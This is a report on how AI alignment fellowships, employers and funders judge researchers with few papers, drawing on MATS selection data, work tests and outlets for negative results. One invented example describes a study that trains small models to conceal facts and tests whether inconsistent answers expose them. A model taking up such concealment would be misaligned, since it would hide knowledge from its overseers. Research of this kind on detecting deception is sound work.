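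A work test predicts best when it resembles the job. A timed programming task suits an Iterator, who will do similar work every week. It is a poor test of someone whose best contribution might be to notice, after two weeks' thought, that a line of experiments rests on a confused definition. Employers could test that skill more directly by giving candidates a flawed safety argument and asking them to find its weakest step. UK AISI already requires research scientists to be able to "poke holes in safety claims". Graders would probably disagree more about the answers than about whether code runs, so each test would need at least two.

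### Why employers expect research taste to matter more

AI tools are changing which skills employers need. MATS heard that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because seniors notice when the AI has designed something badly. Juniors often accept poor code that somebody later has to rewrite. Organizations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organizations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

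UK AISI advertises for people who can supervise AI agents and check their work, and it lists "good research taste" as a requirement for scientists. Resolution plans to have AI models do mathematics and run experiments while people judge which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. It argues that the best human researchers still have better judgment than models, having learned it through long experience and close mentoring. It also hopes to collect data that will improve the models' taste, so the researchers' advantage may not last.

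These forecasts come from people who have been hiring mostly Iterators. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, though it had the impression that demand was shifting towards people with more taste.

If the forecasts are right, conceptual researchers should benefit, because much of their work is choosing and clarifying questions. But employers have no quick test for research taste, so they may rely even more on long trials and references from senior researchers. That would make it even harder for someone outside the network to get a first job.

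## How do alignment fellowships and grantmakers select people?

Alignment employers most trust references from people they know, and newcomers often get one through a fellowship. The main fellowships don't require papers, but competition is intense. Papers seem to help at MATS, where detailed selection data are public. The same data suggest that applications reveal little about how well someone will do once admitted. Grantmakers have to judge people over longer periods, sometimes after a first project has produced nothing.

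### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS has become much harder to get into. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an online discussion, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage).

MATS tells applicants they can show good research through papers, blog posts and open-source projects. It recommends posting findings publicly to build a track record and earn strong references. In January 2026, MATS described its ideal applicant as having technical research experience, "generally at a postgraduate level", or a background suited to policy work. It encouraged people who didn't meet this description to apply anyway.

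For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS assessed applicants in three stages. Applicants first described their background, wrote short answers, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experiments then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants to other tracks, such as theory or strategy, skipped these tests.

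Applicants who reached this stage applied to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors often ran their own work tests and interviews before ranking the applicants they wanted. MATS then made offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants'.

A conceptual researcher can avoid the central coding test by choosing the theory track, but still needs a mentor who wants help with conceptual work.

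### Who analysed MATS's data?

The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, dated 10 May, of applications to the summer 2026 programme and four earlier cohorts. MATS or someone working with it probably did the analysis. It uses mentors' ratings of individual fellows, which presumably came from MATS, and it mentions work by someone called Sanyu. MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did some of the work.

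The analysis also contains mistakes. Different pages put the number of applicants who reached the mentor stage at about 600, 804 and 1,064. Another page, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The analysis is useful as a detailed working document, but any surprising result needs confirmation from another source.

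### How MATS scored applicants in 2026

In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time instead of leaving it to each stream. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first AI screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36% |
| Got at least a test or interview from a stream | 519 | 24% |
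| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The largest cut, of 1,187 people, came between the first screen and the mentor stage. An AI model graded applications at this point, so an applicant with unusual or unpublished work first needed a good grade from the model.

On the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

*composite* = 0.50 × *research skills* × *relevance* + 0.35 × *technical execution* + 0.15 × *soft skills*

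Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the streams they had chosen, 0.85 if it came from an adjacent field and 0.60 if it came from a distant one. Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%.

Two hypothetical candidates are scored from 0 to 4 on each part. The first has several papers in computer vision, a field only adjacent to alignment, and gets 4 for research skills. The second has done relevant alignment experiments but hasn't published them, and gets 3. Both get 3 for machine learning, mathematics and soft skills, and 2 for software.

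| | Papers in an adjacent field | Relevant unpublished work |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Technical execution | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Soft skills | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Composite | 3.10 | 2.90 |

The published candidate wins narrowly. If their papers were in a distant field, their score would fall to 2.60 and the unpublished candidate would win. The relevance rule therefore helps people who have worked on alignment without publishing, but only if the model's score reflects the quality of their work.

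*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes how the model labelled each of an applicant's skills as Familiar, Applied or Expert. "Expert" required deep evidence, such as publications or leadership, so someone with good unpublished experiments might get only "Applied". If that lowered the second candidate's research skills score to 2, the composite would be 2.40.

The formula also favored people who build things, since machine learning and software engineering made up 28% of the total weight, compared with 7% for mathematics. MATS chose these weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would best have matched the mentors' choices, and got 57% for research skills and relevance, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software, 5% for soft skills and nothing for machine learning. Mentors may therefore have given mathematics more weight than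 the formula did. But only 65 of the people in this calculation had been ranked by a mentor, and the new weights improved the predictions only slightly.

Applicants could choose several tracks, and the totals suggest that including the empirical one helped. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who chose it, 6.4% of whom got an offer, compared with 3.7% (19) of the 520 people who didn't. The 520 include many policy applicants, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how theorists fared. At least 17 of the 36 people on the theory track who got offers had also chosen the empirical track.

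### Whether mentors agreed with the scores

The analysis uses a statistic called AUC to measure agreement. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite score among all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the mentor stage. The first figure is partly circular, because applicants with low scores rarely reached the mentors and so couldn't be ranked by them, however good they were. Even the second figure shows only that the applicants mentors wanted tended to have higher scores, not that they did better research.

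Some applicants got past the central scoring because a mentor knew them. Neel Nanda, a mentor with a separate selection process, had trained 23 of the applicants. The central scoring rejected 14 of them, but streams ranked 8 of those 14 anyway, according to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. Nanda had presumably seen evidence that a written application didn't capture. Mentors hadn't yet rated the 2026 cohort at the time of the analysis, so it doesn't show how good these 8 were as fellows.

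*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who didn't. This fits what employers told MATS about trusting people they know. But an applicant with such a referee has usually already worked in the field, so the gap doesn't show how much the reference itself helped.

Rejected applicants have some reason to try again. *10.0 process & design questions* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants will have improved since they first applied, and the weakest may not have reapplied.

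### Whether applications predict performance

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well applications predict the average of these ratings. It uses R², the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model can account for, so 100% would mean that the applications predicted every rating exactly.

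The last column of this table shows roughly how much of the variation meaningless features would have explained. A model with many features and few people fits some of the variation by chance. The figures assume five features for cohort 7 and nine for the other two, the numbers the analysis seems to have used.

| Cohort | Fellows in the model | R² | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
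| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

The text's claim that applications explained less than 25% of the variation contradicts its own results for cohorts 8 and 9. The standard correction for luck would lower the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%, but the analysis doesn't mention applying it. With or without this correction, applications left most of the differences between fellows unexplained.

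Noisy ratings, as well as bad selection, could explain the poor predictions, because no selection method can predict a noisy rating very accurately. A fellow's rating also depends on the project, how well they get on with the mentor and how generous the mentor is. The MATS selection analysis found that one overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation across the four ratings, so mentors may not have judged each quality separately.

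People seem to have been better judges than the simplest AI method. In cohorts 8 and 9, four central review scores, which the analysis describes as human-graded, explained 16% and 18% of the variation. Counts of the skills an AI labelled Familiar, Applied and Expert explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would produce. The full 2026 scoring uses more information than these counts, so it may do better.

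### The puzzle of the coding test

In cohorts 7 to 9, MATS used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among fellows, higher scores did not go with better ratings from mentors later on (the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

Coding may still matter, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and selection can hide its effect. Suppose that applicants have 0, 1 or 2 points for coding and the same for judgment, with every combination equally common, and that performance is the total. Among all applicants, each extra coding point raises average performance by one. If the programme admits only people with at least three points in total, fellows with one coding point must all have two for judgment, so they total 3. Fellows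 with two coding points average 3.5. The extra coding point now raises average performance by only half a point, which might be impossible to detect in a group of 60 people with noisy ratings.

The CodeSignal test also excludes people who can't code at all, so the data can't show how they would have done. The analysis still recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still had a coding assessment for its January 2027 programme, although it might use the results differently.

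MATS could learn more by following up applicants near the cutoff. In summer 2026, it waitlisted 63 people after mentors had ranked them. Experts could estimate how much the programme helps by comparing the later work of the lowest-ranked people admitted with that of waitlisted people who never got a place, without knowing who was in which group. To test the coding score itself, MATS would have to admit a few people with low scores who looked good in other ways.

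### How much the publication record adds

The MATS selection analysis calls the publication record the "most consistent signal across cohorts" and recommends that reviewers keep scoring it. Its summary of several cohorts, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, says this score predicts both mentor ratings and later papers.

The detailed page on ratings doesn't support the first part. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and cohort 7 had no publication score. There may be a modest relationship in the other two cohorts, but the page doesn't establish one.

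There is better evidence that past papers predict future ones. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tested whether applications could identify fellows who went on to publish. The AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.78, and in cohorts 8 and 9 the publication record contributed most. These figures are probably too high, because each model was built and tested on the same few people. The 87 fellows in cohort 9 had had about six months to publish, and only 13 had done so.

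This result is unsurprising, since someone who has published before may already have another paper under way. It gives MATS a reason to favour published applicants if it wants papers soon. But a fellow who spends the programme clarifying a difficult argument could do excellent work and still count as a failure on this measure.

### MATS's test of research taste

In 2026, many empirical streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. A person can do well on such a test without any publications. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people.

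| Grade | People | Share ranked by a stream | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Flagged for cheating with AI | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did for the same people, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test measures something the composite doesn't. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.67, though *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* puts this improvement just within the range of chance.

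Mentors probably saw the test results before ranking applicants, since they seem to have avoided applicants flagged for cheating. If so, the test predicted their choices partly because they relied on it. Nobody yet knew whether high scorers went on to do better research.

In the last row of the table, applicants flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the best honest ones, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes such tests will replace papers. A test taken at home may therefore be measuring the applicant's AI model, and anyone who misused AI undetected would have been counted among the high scorers. A live conversation about the same scenario would be harder to fake, but a mentor would have to spend time on each applicant.

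### What critics would measure instead

Some people in the field, including former fellows, think MATS selects too much for coding and too little for understanding why advanced AI might be dangerous. One suggestion is a closed-book test, taken without the internet or AI, on questions such as why training a system to earn rewards might lead it to seek power. Defenders reply that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can pursue, and that useful experiments now need strong engineers.

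In 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. This kind of test is quick to mark, but it rewards agreement with the reference ordering as well as understanding. A conceptual researcher who had thought hard about the question and reached an unusual conclusion could lose marks. Written explanations would be fairer, but they would take longer to mark.

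Another criticism is that a cohort's average rating doesn't show how many exceptional fellows it has. A cohort of fellows all rated 7 out of 10 has the same average as one split evenly between 5s and 9s, but the second is far more valuable if most progress comes from exceptional researchers. Selecting for dependable coding skills could produce the first kind of cohort.

The MATS side of *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* concedes that the share of strong Connectors, the people who create new research directions, seems to have fallen. It says their number has generally risen as the programme has grown, and credits this to a measure of research diversity that MATS uses to choose mentors. It also says that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently increased. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average overall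 ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 to 9, an uneven rise at best. Better ratings wouldn't answer the critics, because they disagree with what many mentors value.

Fellows may need a paper or a tool to get their next job, so they have reason to choose projects with visible results even if a mentor would like them to spend three months thinking. One mentor has tried to avoid this problem by choosing people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling that they had to produce anything.

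### How other fellowships compare

Anthropic's fellowship accepts people without papers and tries to ensure that each fellow produces one. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or publications, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming. Opportunities for Youth's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2026) lists an initial review, reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion as selection steps.

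Anthropic's fellows work on an empirical project for four months, and the company reports that more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. The program could be a quick way for an engineer with few publications to add one, but it is much less suited to someone who works mainly with arguments.

Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit, runs the Astra Fellowship, which has separate streams for different kinds of work. For the *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Constellation asks for good Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and some mentors also want strong research taste. Papers and other writing samples are optional. Applicants take a coding test and then work tests before an interview.

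Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* has no general coding test. Constellation highly recommends that applicants send written work, which can be blog posts, and mentors may set their own tests or ask for more writing. Most fellows work on their mentor's priorities, but Constellation expects to let a few pursue independent strategy research and sets a high bar for them. This is one of the better openings for a conceptual researcher who works on strategy questions and has already written something.

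Both streams require at least two references and encourage applicants to include one from Constellation's network. Applicants who don't know anyone in the network can still apply, but are at a disadvantage.

| Programme | Papers | Main tests | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, empirical track | help, but other work counts | research taste, coding, mentors' own tests | depends on the mentor |
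| MATS, theory track | help, but other work counts | written answers, mentors' own tests | yes |
| Anthropic Fellows | not required | technical assessments, research discussion | projects are mainly empirical |
| Astra, empirical | optional | coding and work tests | projects are mainly empirical |
| Astra, strategy and governance | one kind of writing sample | mentors' own tests or writing samples | yes, on strategy |

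Two smaller programmes suit different people because they are designed differently. LASR Labs in London puts participants into small teams that each write a paper, so it suits people who want to add a publication quickly. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and physics. Someone with a strong record in one of those fields might look like a beginner to an empirical machine learning programme but not to PIBBSS.

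### Funding people to work independently

Researchers who don't want a job or a mentor can apply for a grant. MATS points people with independent projects to several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes mostly large grants to organizations but has also supported individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund has specialized in smaller grants, often to pay one person for some months of research, and has published its managers' reasons for some of these grants.

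A grantmaker has to judge both the person and the plan. A fellow's mentor will notice within weeks if the project is going badly, but an independent researcher may work alone for a year. Funders therefore have reason to look for evidence that the applicant can work without supervision, such as an earlier project they ran themselves or a reference from someone who has watched them work independently. A good series of posts the applicant wrote alone may be stronger evidence of this than a paper written with a famous supervisor.

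The MATS Residency will support up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each. MATS says applicants don't need a PhD or an extensive publication record, and it expects some to have done their best work in secret or outside research jobs. Each applicant sends a plan, one work sample and two references. If their strongest work is confidential, referees can vouch for it instead.

This removes some, but not all, of the disadvantages of a thin record. In its announcement, MATS says the Residency is for people with "a substantial body of work" and that one of its three tracks isn't for anyone new to research. An applicant whose only long project failed would still have to show that the work was substantial. MATS planned to choose the first residents by the end of 2026, so it is too early to know how many have few publications.

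MATS wants residents to feel free to take risks, but it also expects each to leave with plenty of work that others can review. A theorist who spends 18 months learning that an approach can't succeed would need to write a good account of why.

### Renewing a grant after a project fails

A failed project is weak evidence against a researcher if the project was likely to fail even in good hands. Suppose good researchers succeed at 30% of their ambitious one-year projects and weak researchers succeed at 10%. If a funder initially thinks a researcher is equally likely to be good or weak, one failure should lower its estimate that they are good only from 50% to 44%.

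The funder can learn more from how the project failed. Suppose that when a project is going to fail, 60% of good researchers find the fatal problem in the first three months, but only 20% of weak ones do. If this researcher found it that early, the funder should raise its estimate that they are good to 70%. If they took longer, the estimate should fall to 28%. A funder that looks only at the lack of papers would make the same estimate in both cases.

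Agreeing in advance on what would count as failure can make this easier. Applicants to the Residency's Incubation track, which is for new research agendas and organizations, have to say what they will test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop. A later reviewer can then check whether they noticed the evidence and acted on it. This works only if the conditions are specific, because almost anyone could claim to have followed a plan like "I will stop if the idea seems unpromising."

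MATS already makes a similar decision when fellows ask to continue after the first 12 weeks. It bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of two milestones, which in the past were a research plan and a poster presentation. Because the reviewers don't know whose work they are reading, a long publication record can't sway them. MATS says it grants more than 80% of extension requests, so a fellow whose first idea didn't work out probably has a reasonable chance if the mentor still supports them.

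## How can conceptual or failed work be shown and judged?

An evaluator can judge a project that produced no paper if the researcher kept a plan written before the work began, the results, the reasons for stopping, and the name of someone who observed the work. Keeping this record takes little effort, but reading it takes far longer than counting papers. Few outlets certify this kind of work in a form that outsiders recognize.

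### Three projects with nothing to list

Suppose three researchers each spent last year on one project and have no paper to show for it. The first tested a promising idea properly and found that it was false. The second tested a similar idea, but his code had a bug, his experiments had no proper comparison, and the year ended before he knew whether the idea worked. The third developed an argument against a popular safety method. Two specialists found it persuasive, but no conference would accept a paper without experiments. All three CVs have the same gap, although most employers would want to interview only the first and third.

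A dated plan helps separate the first two. If a researcher wrote down in advance what result would make her give up, an evaluator can check whether she stopped because of the evidence or because she ran out of time. A specialist can tell from her code and notes whether the experiment would have detected an effect if there had been one. She should be able to name something she ruled out, such as the possibility that the method only needed more data, whereas the second researcher can report only that nothing worked. A collaborator can say who had the idea, who found the flaw and whether the written account leaves out anything embarrassing.

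The third researcher's main evidence is the argument itself, so somebody has to read it. Dated drafts help by showing how the argument changed in response to objections. A critic may be a better referee than a friend, because someone who spent a day answering an argument whose conclusion they reject must have thought it worth answering.

### A failed project that a stranger can judge

In this invented example, a researcher wants to catch AI models that conceal what they know. An earlier paper proposed that a model hiding a fact will contradict itself more across different wordings of a question than a model that doesn't know the answer. On 2 March, she emails a colleague a one-page plan to test this. She will train a model to conceal 200 facts, pick 200 others that it never learned, ask about each in five wordings and score how much the answers disagree. She will measure how well the scores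 separate the two groups using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. She allows twelve weeks and will stop early if the AUC is below 0.65 on two models.

In week three she gets an AUC of 0.81. Then she notices that her questions about concealed facts are longer, and that the model answers long questions less consistently regardless of topic. When she matches the lengths, the AUC falls to 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.60. A second model gives 0.52, and using twenty wordings instead of five gives 0.55. She stops in week seven and writes four pages.

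The write-up covers the problem, the method, the outcome, the reason for the failure and the limits of the result. She explains that she used two small models she had trained to hide facts, and that a larger model that learned to deceive in some other way might behave differently. She links to the plan, the code and the saved answers, so anyone can recompute the figures without training a model. Her colleague confirms the date of the plan and that she found the length problem herself.

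A stranger can see from this that the test failed her standard on the first model, and that too small a sample can't be the explanation, because the confidence interval excludes 0.65. They can also see that she distrusted a result she had hoped for. If she had stopped checking in week three, she could have written a more exciting paper about an AUC of 0.81, and a conference might well have accepted it.

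A worse write-up of the same project might say that the team "explored whether inconsistency reveals concealed knowledge, obtained mixed results and moved on", which the second researcher could also have written.

### Outlets and what they certify

The quickest place to publish such a write-up is LessWrong, a public discussion site, or its companion, the Alignment Forum, where only approved members can post directly. Pablo (2022) quotes the Alignment Forum's founders, who chose a forum over a journal or conference because they expected "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". But the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, say that online work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. A post's score therefore shows mainly that people liked it. An evaluator can learn more from the comments, especially if a specialist raised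 a serious objection and the author answered it.

A preprint looks more like a paper but is only slightly better evidence of quality, and some conceptual work can no longer be posted as one straight away. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Presentation can also affect whether arXiv accepts a paper. It rejected Neel Nanda's account of how a small neural network learned a kind of arithmetic, first as a "blog post" and again after Nanda had put it into standard academic format. A heavily revised version later became a spotlight paper at ICLR 2023.

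Some workshops specialize in disappointing results. For its 2026 workshop at ICLR, ICBINB, short for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for four-page papers with the same four parts as the invented write-up. It also accepted two-page papers that didn't need all four parts, and offered an award for the most surprising negative result. The method was supposed to come from earlier literature, so a researcher's own failed new idea would have fitted less well. Some of these papers count as formal publications, since PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025) archived papers from the previous year's workshop.

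*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is probably the best established venue for careful work with an unexciting result. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* require reviewers to judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would find the results interesting. Reviewers aren't allowed to reject a paper because the method isn't novel or doesn't beat a record. If the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors can claim less. But reviewers can still reject a paper that reruns someone's experiment without teaching readers anything general.

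TMLR reported an acceptance rate of 69% for 2024, or 51% counting papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. The lower figure is about twice the rate at the main conferences. An employer should treat acceptance as evidence that a paper's claims are sound, and look elsewhere for evidence that they matter. TMLR marks importance separately, with a "Featured" certificate for papers that would probably have been spotlights or orals at a top conference, according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. In October 2025, TMLR announced another certificate in its *News* as it joined a scheme for presenting journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS chose 64 TMLR papers for presentation in 2026.

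MacKinlay and Riedel, managing editors of the new Alignment Journal, write in *An alignment journal* that it is meant for work that is too careful for a blog post but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. They want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, including "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results, such as failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. The journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. It may still not publish more speculative philosophy. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that publishing work with less objective standards could hurt a new journal's reputation.

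| Outlet | Who checks the work | Would it take the concealment project? | Would it take a purely verbal argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum | whoever chooses to comment | yes | yes |
| arXiv | moderators, for basic standards | probably | not before peer review, if it counts as a position paper |
| ICBINB | workshop reviewers | yes, a close fit | unlikely |
| TMLR | at least three reviewers | yes, if the lesson is general enough | unlikely |
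| Alignment Journal | specialists, whom it plans to pay | probably not, since it depends on particular models | yes, if it is precise enough |

The 2024 MATS extension gives some idea of how much a count of conference papers misses. About 75% of participants published something. MATS reported that 57% had a paper accepted at a conference, but described this once as a share of all participants and once as a share of those who had published, which would be 43% of all participants. So about 18% of participants on the first reading, or 32% on the second, had published work that no conference had accepted. A count of conference papers alone would group them with the quarter who had published nothing.

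### DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, published a failure from its extensive work on sparse autoencoders. These small networks redescribe a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand.

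Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if these tools were ever going to be very useful, they should already beat simpler methods at something. They tested the tools on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that weren't in the detector's training data. The simpler method was a linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on the model's activity.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too few chatbot conversations, so it trained them on more. This closed only about half the gap.

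Smith and colleagues also disclosed that the comparison was slightly unfair. They had used the autoencoders to find and remove misleading formatting differences in the data, which may have helped the probe. They didn't claim to know why the autoencoders had failed, but this failure and similar results from other groups led them to put basic research on the method aside for the time being. They published the work as an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper.

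A moderator chose the post for promotion on the forum, praising it for reporting negative results and not overstating how much they had changed the team's views. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, was grateful for the experiments but disputed what they showed. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe on this task, so the result counted as much against interpretability in general as against this tool. A team member replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and known technical flaws, and admitted that colleagues disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. Marks then conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's workings had reason to change their minds.

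A hiring manager could learn more about these researchers' judgment from that exchange than from a conference acceptance. But the researchers already had jobs and reputations, and thousands of people cared about the method. A newcomer who reports that her unknown idea failed may get no comments.

Main-track reviewers also accept negative results on popular methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an ICML paper co-written by two people who also worked on the DeepMind post. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team points out that few earlier studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods. At ICML 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were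 known.

### Should conceptual researchers write for machine learning venues?

David Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, thinks alignment researchers outside universities publish too little. In *Publish or perish*, he argues that people who talk only to colleagues miss out on experts they have never met, just as more of those experts are becoming interested in safety. He suggests that funders make funding conditional on legible outputs. More cynically, he adds that researchers who don't publish properly face less competition, because anyone who wants to work on their topic has to come to them.

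Several people who replied agreed with the main argument. One had shown forum articles to machine learning colleagues, and some couldn't tell what the articles meant, let alone whether they were wrong. Another warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress when a reviewer would quickly see that you are repeating older work. Publishing mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only their own time will do too little of it.

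The main opposing reply came from a full-time alignment researcher, who thought that getting results into a conference would cut the useful work on some projects by half or more, particularly if it affected which questions people chose. Thousands of academics already have to produce work that others can easily assess, and many split results into extra papers or chase fashionable topics. He hadn't written a peer-reviewed paper on alignment in two years, but believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the time on papers.

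Writing up a finished argument seems to take a bearable amount of time. One researcher logged 89 hours turning a conceptual forum post into a preprint, and a co-author estimated spending another 20 to 60. Together that is about three or four weeks of full-time work, and the co-author thought much of it had improved the paper. A conference submission would have taken longer, because it would have meant answering reviews and perhaps facing a rejection or two.

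Choosing a different question to please reviewers could do far more harm, because a researcher might spend years on the wrong problem. Conference deadlines influenced what participants focused on even in the MATS extension, where they had a lot of freedom. This is a good reason for funders not to require conference papers from everyone. Still, it probably makes sense for a researcher with a thin record to choose the question first and then turn one finished piece of work into a proper paper. One of Krueger's supporters likewise advised people who had never published to do it at least once.

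Some people on both sides liked the compromise of posting papers to arXiv without submitting them to a conference. arXiv's 2025 rule has made this harder for the people who most needed it, because moderators may classify an argument without experiments or proofs as a position paper.

### What evaluators can change

Evaluators could read a few works chosen by the candidate, as the Computing Research Association has long advised. If they lack the expertise to judge the works, they could pay someone who has it. The organizers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offered reviewers $200 to $400 per review, plus $100 for writing a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The Alignment Journal, which plans to do the same, reports very little conflict between authors and reviewers over these summaries. At about $300 a review, a grantmaker could have an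 expert review one work by each of ten finalists for $3,000, which is small compared with a year's salary.

An earlier trial shows that finding the right reader is difficult. For the first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, from the same conference series, the organizers assigned reviewers at random, so people often read work outside their expertise. The nine papers took more than eight months to come out. Neither trial tested whether employers or funders make better decisions with expert summaries.

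A narrative CV replaces or supplements the list of papers with short written answers about what a person has contributed. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a template in 2019, and UKRI, the country's main public research funder, now uses a version of it. Applicants describe their contributions to knowledge, to other people's development, to the research community and to society, so they can explain a failed project or an influential argument that never became a paper. But narrative CVs take longer to read, and they favour fluent writers and people who are comfortable praising themselves. Funders have mostly evaluated the format by asking applicants and reviewers for their opinions, which can't show whether it helps to pick better researchers. To test this, a funder could give one panel the applicants' publication lists and another panel their narratives,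 then have experts judge the later work of all the applicants, including those it rejected.

Interviewers for alignment jobs already ask what candidates would do differently in a past project. They should ask everyone about a failure, including those with many papers, who must have had failures too. Otherwise only people with thin records have to defend how they spent their time.

Mentors could also report on failed projects in the structured evaluations that MATS has proposed. Mentors' ratings of different qualities tend to reflect one overall impression, so asking about specific events would help. A mentor could say when the fellow first doubted the idea, what they did next and whether anyone had to tell them to stop.

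### Is it too easy to tell a good story about failure?

Almost anyone can describe a failed project as a brave attempt that taught them a lot, and a language model can now write the account. Suppose half of the candidates with a failed project ran it well, and 80% of them can tell a convincing story in an interview, compared with 60% of the rest. A convincing story then raises the chance that a candidate ran the project well from 50% to only 57%.

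Evidence that an employer can check is more useful than a story. Suppose that 60% of those who ran their project well, but only 15% of the others, can produce a dated plan, results that fit the story and a colleague who confirms it. Someone with all three then has an 80% chance of having run the project well. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the groups is plausible for the reason Spence gave. Telling a story takes both groups about the same effort, whereas producing the record is easy for people who kept it at the time and hard for anyone else. Authors can alter the dates in a code repository's history, so an email to a colleague or a public post is better proof of when they wrote the plan.

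On the same odds, a candidate without such a record would have only a 32% chance of having run the project well. That could be unfair to people who can't share confidential work or who never knew anyone would ask for a record. A funder or fellowship can avoid much of this problem by asking for a dated plan at the start of every project it supports. For older projects, a detailed conversation with the candidate and a collaborator may be the best an evaluator can do.

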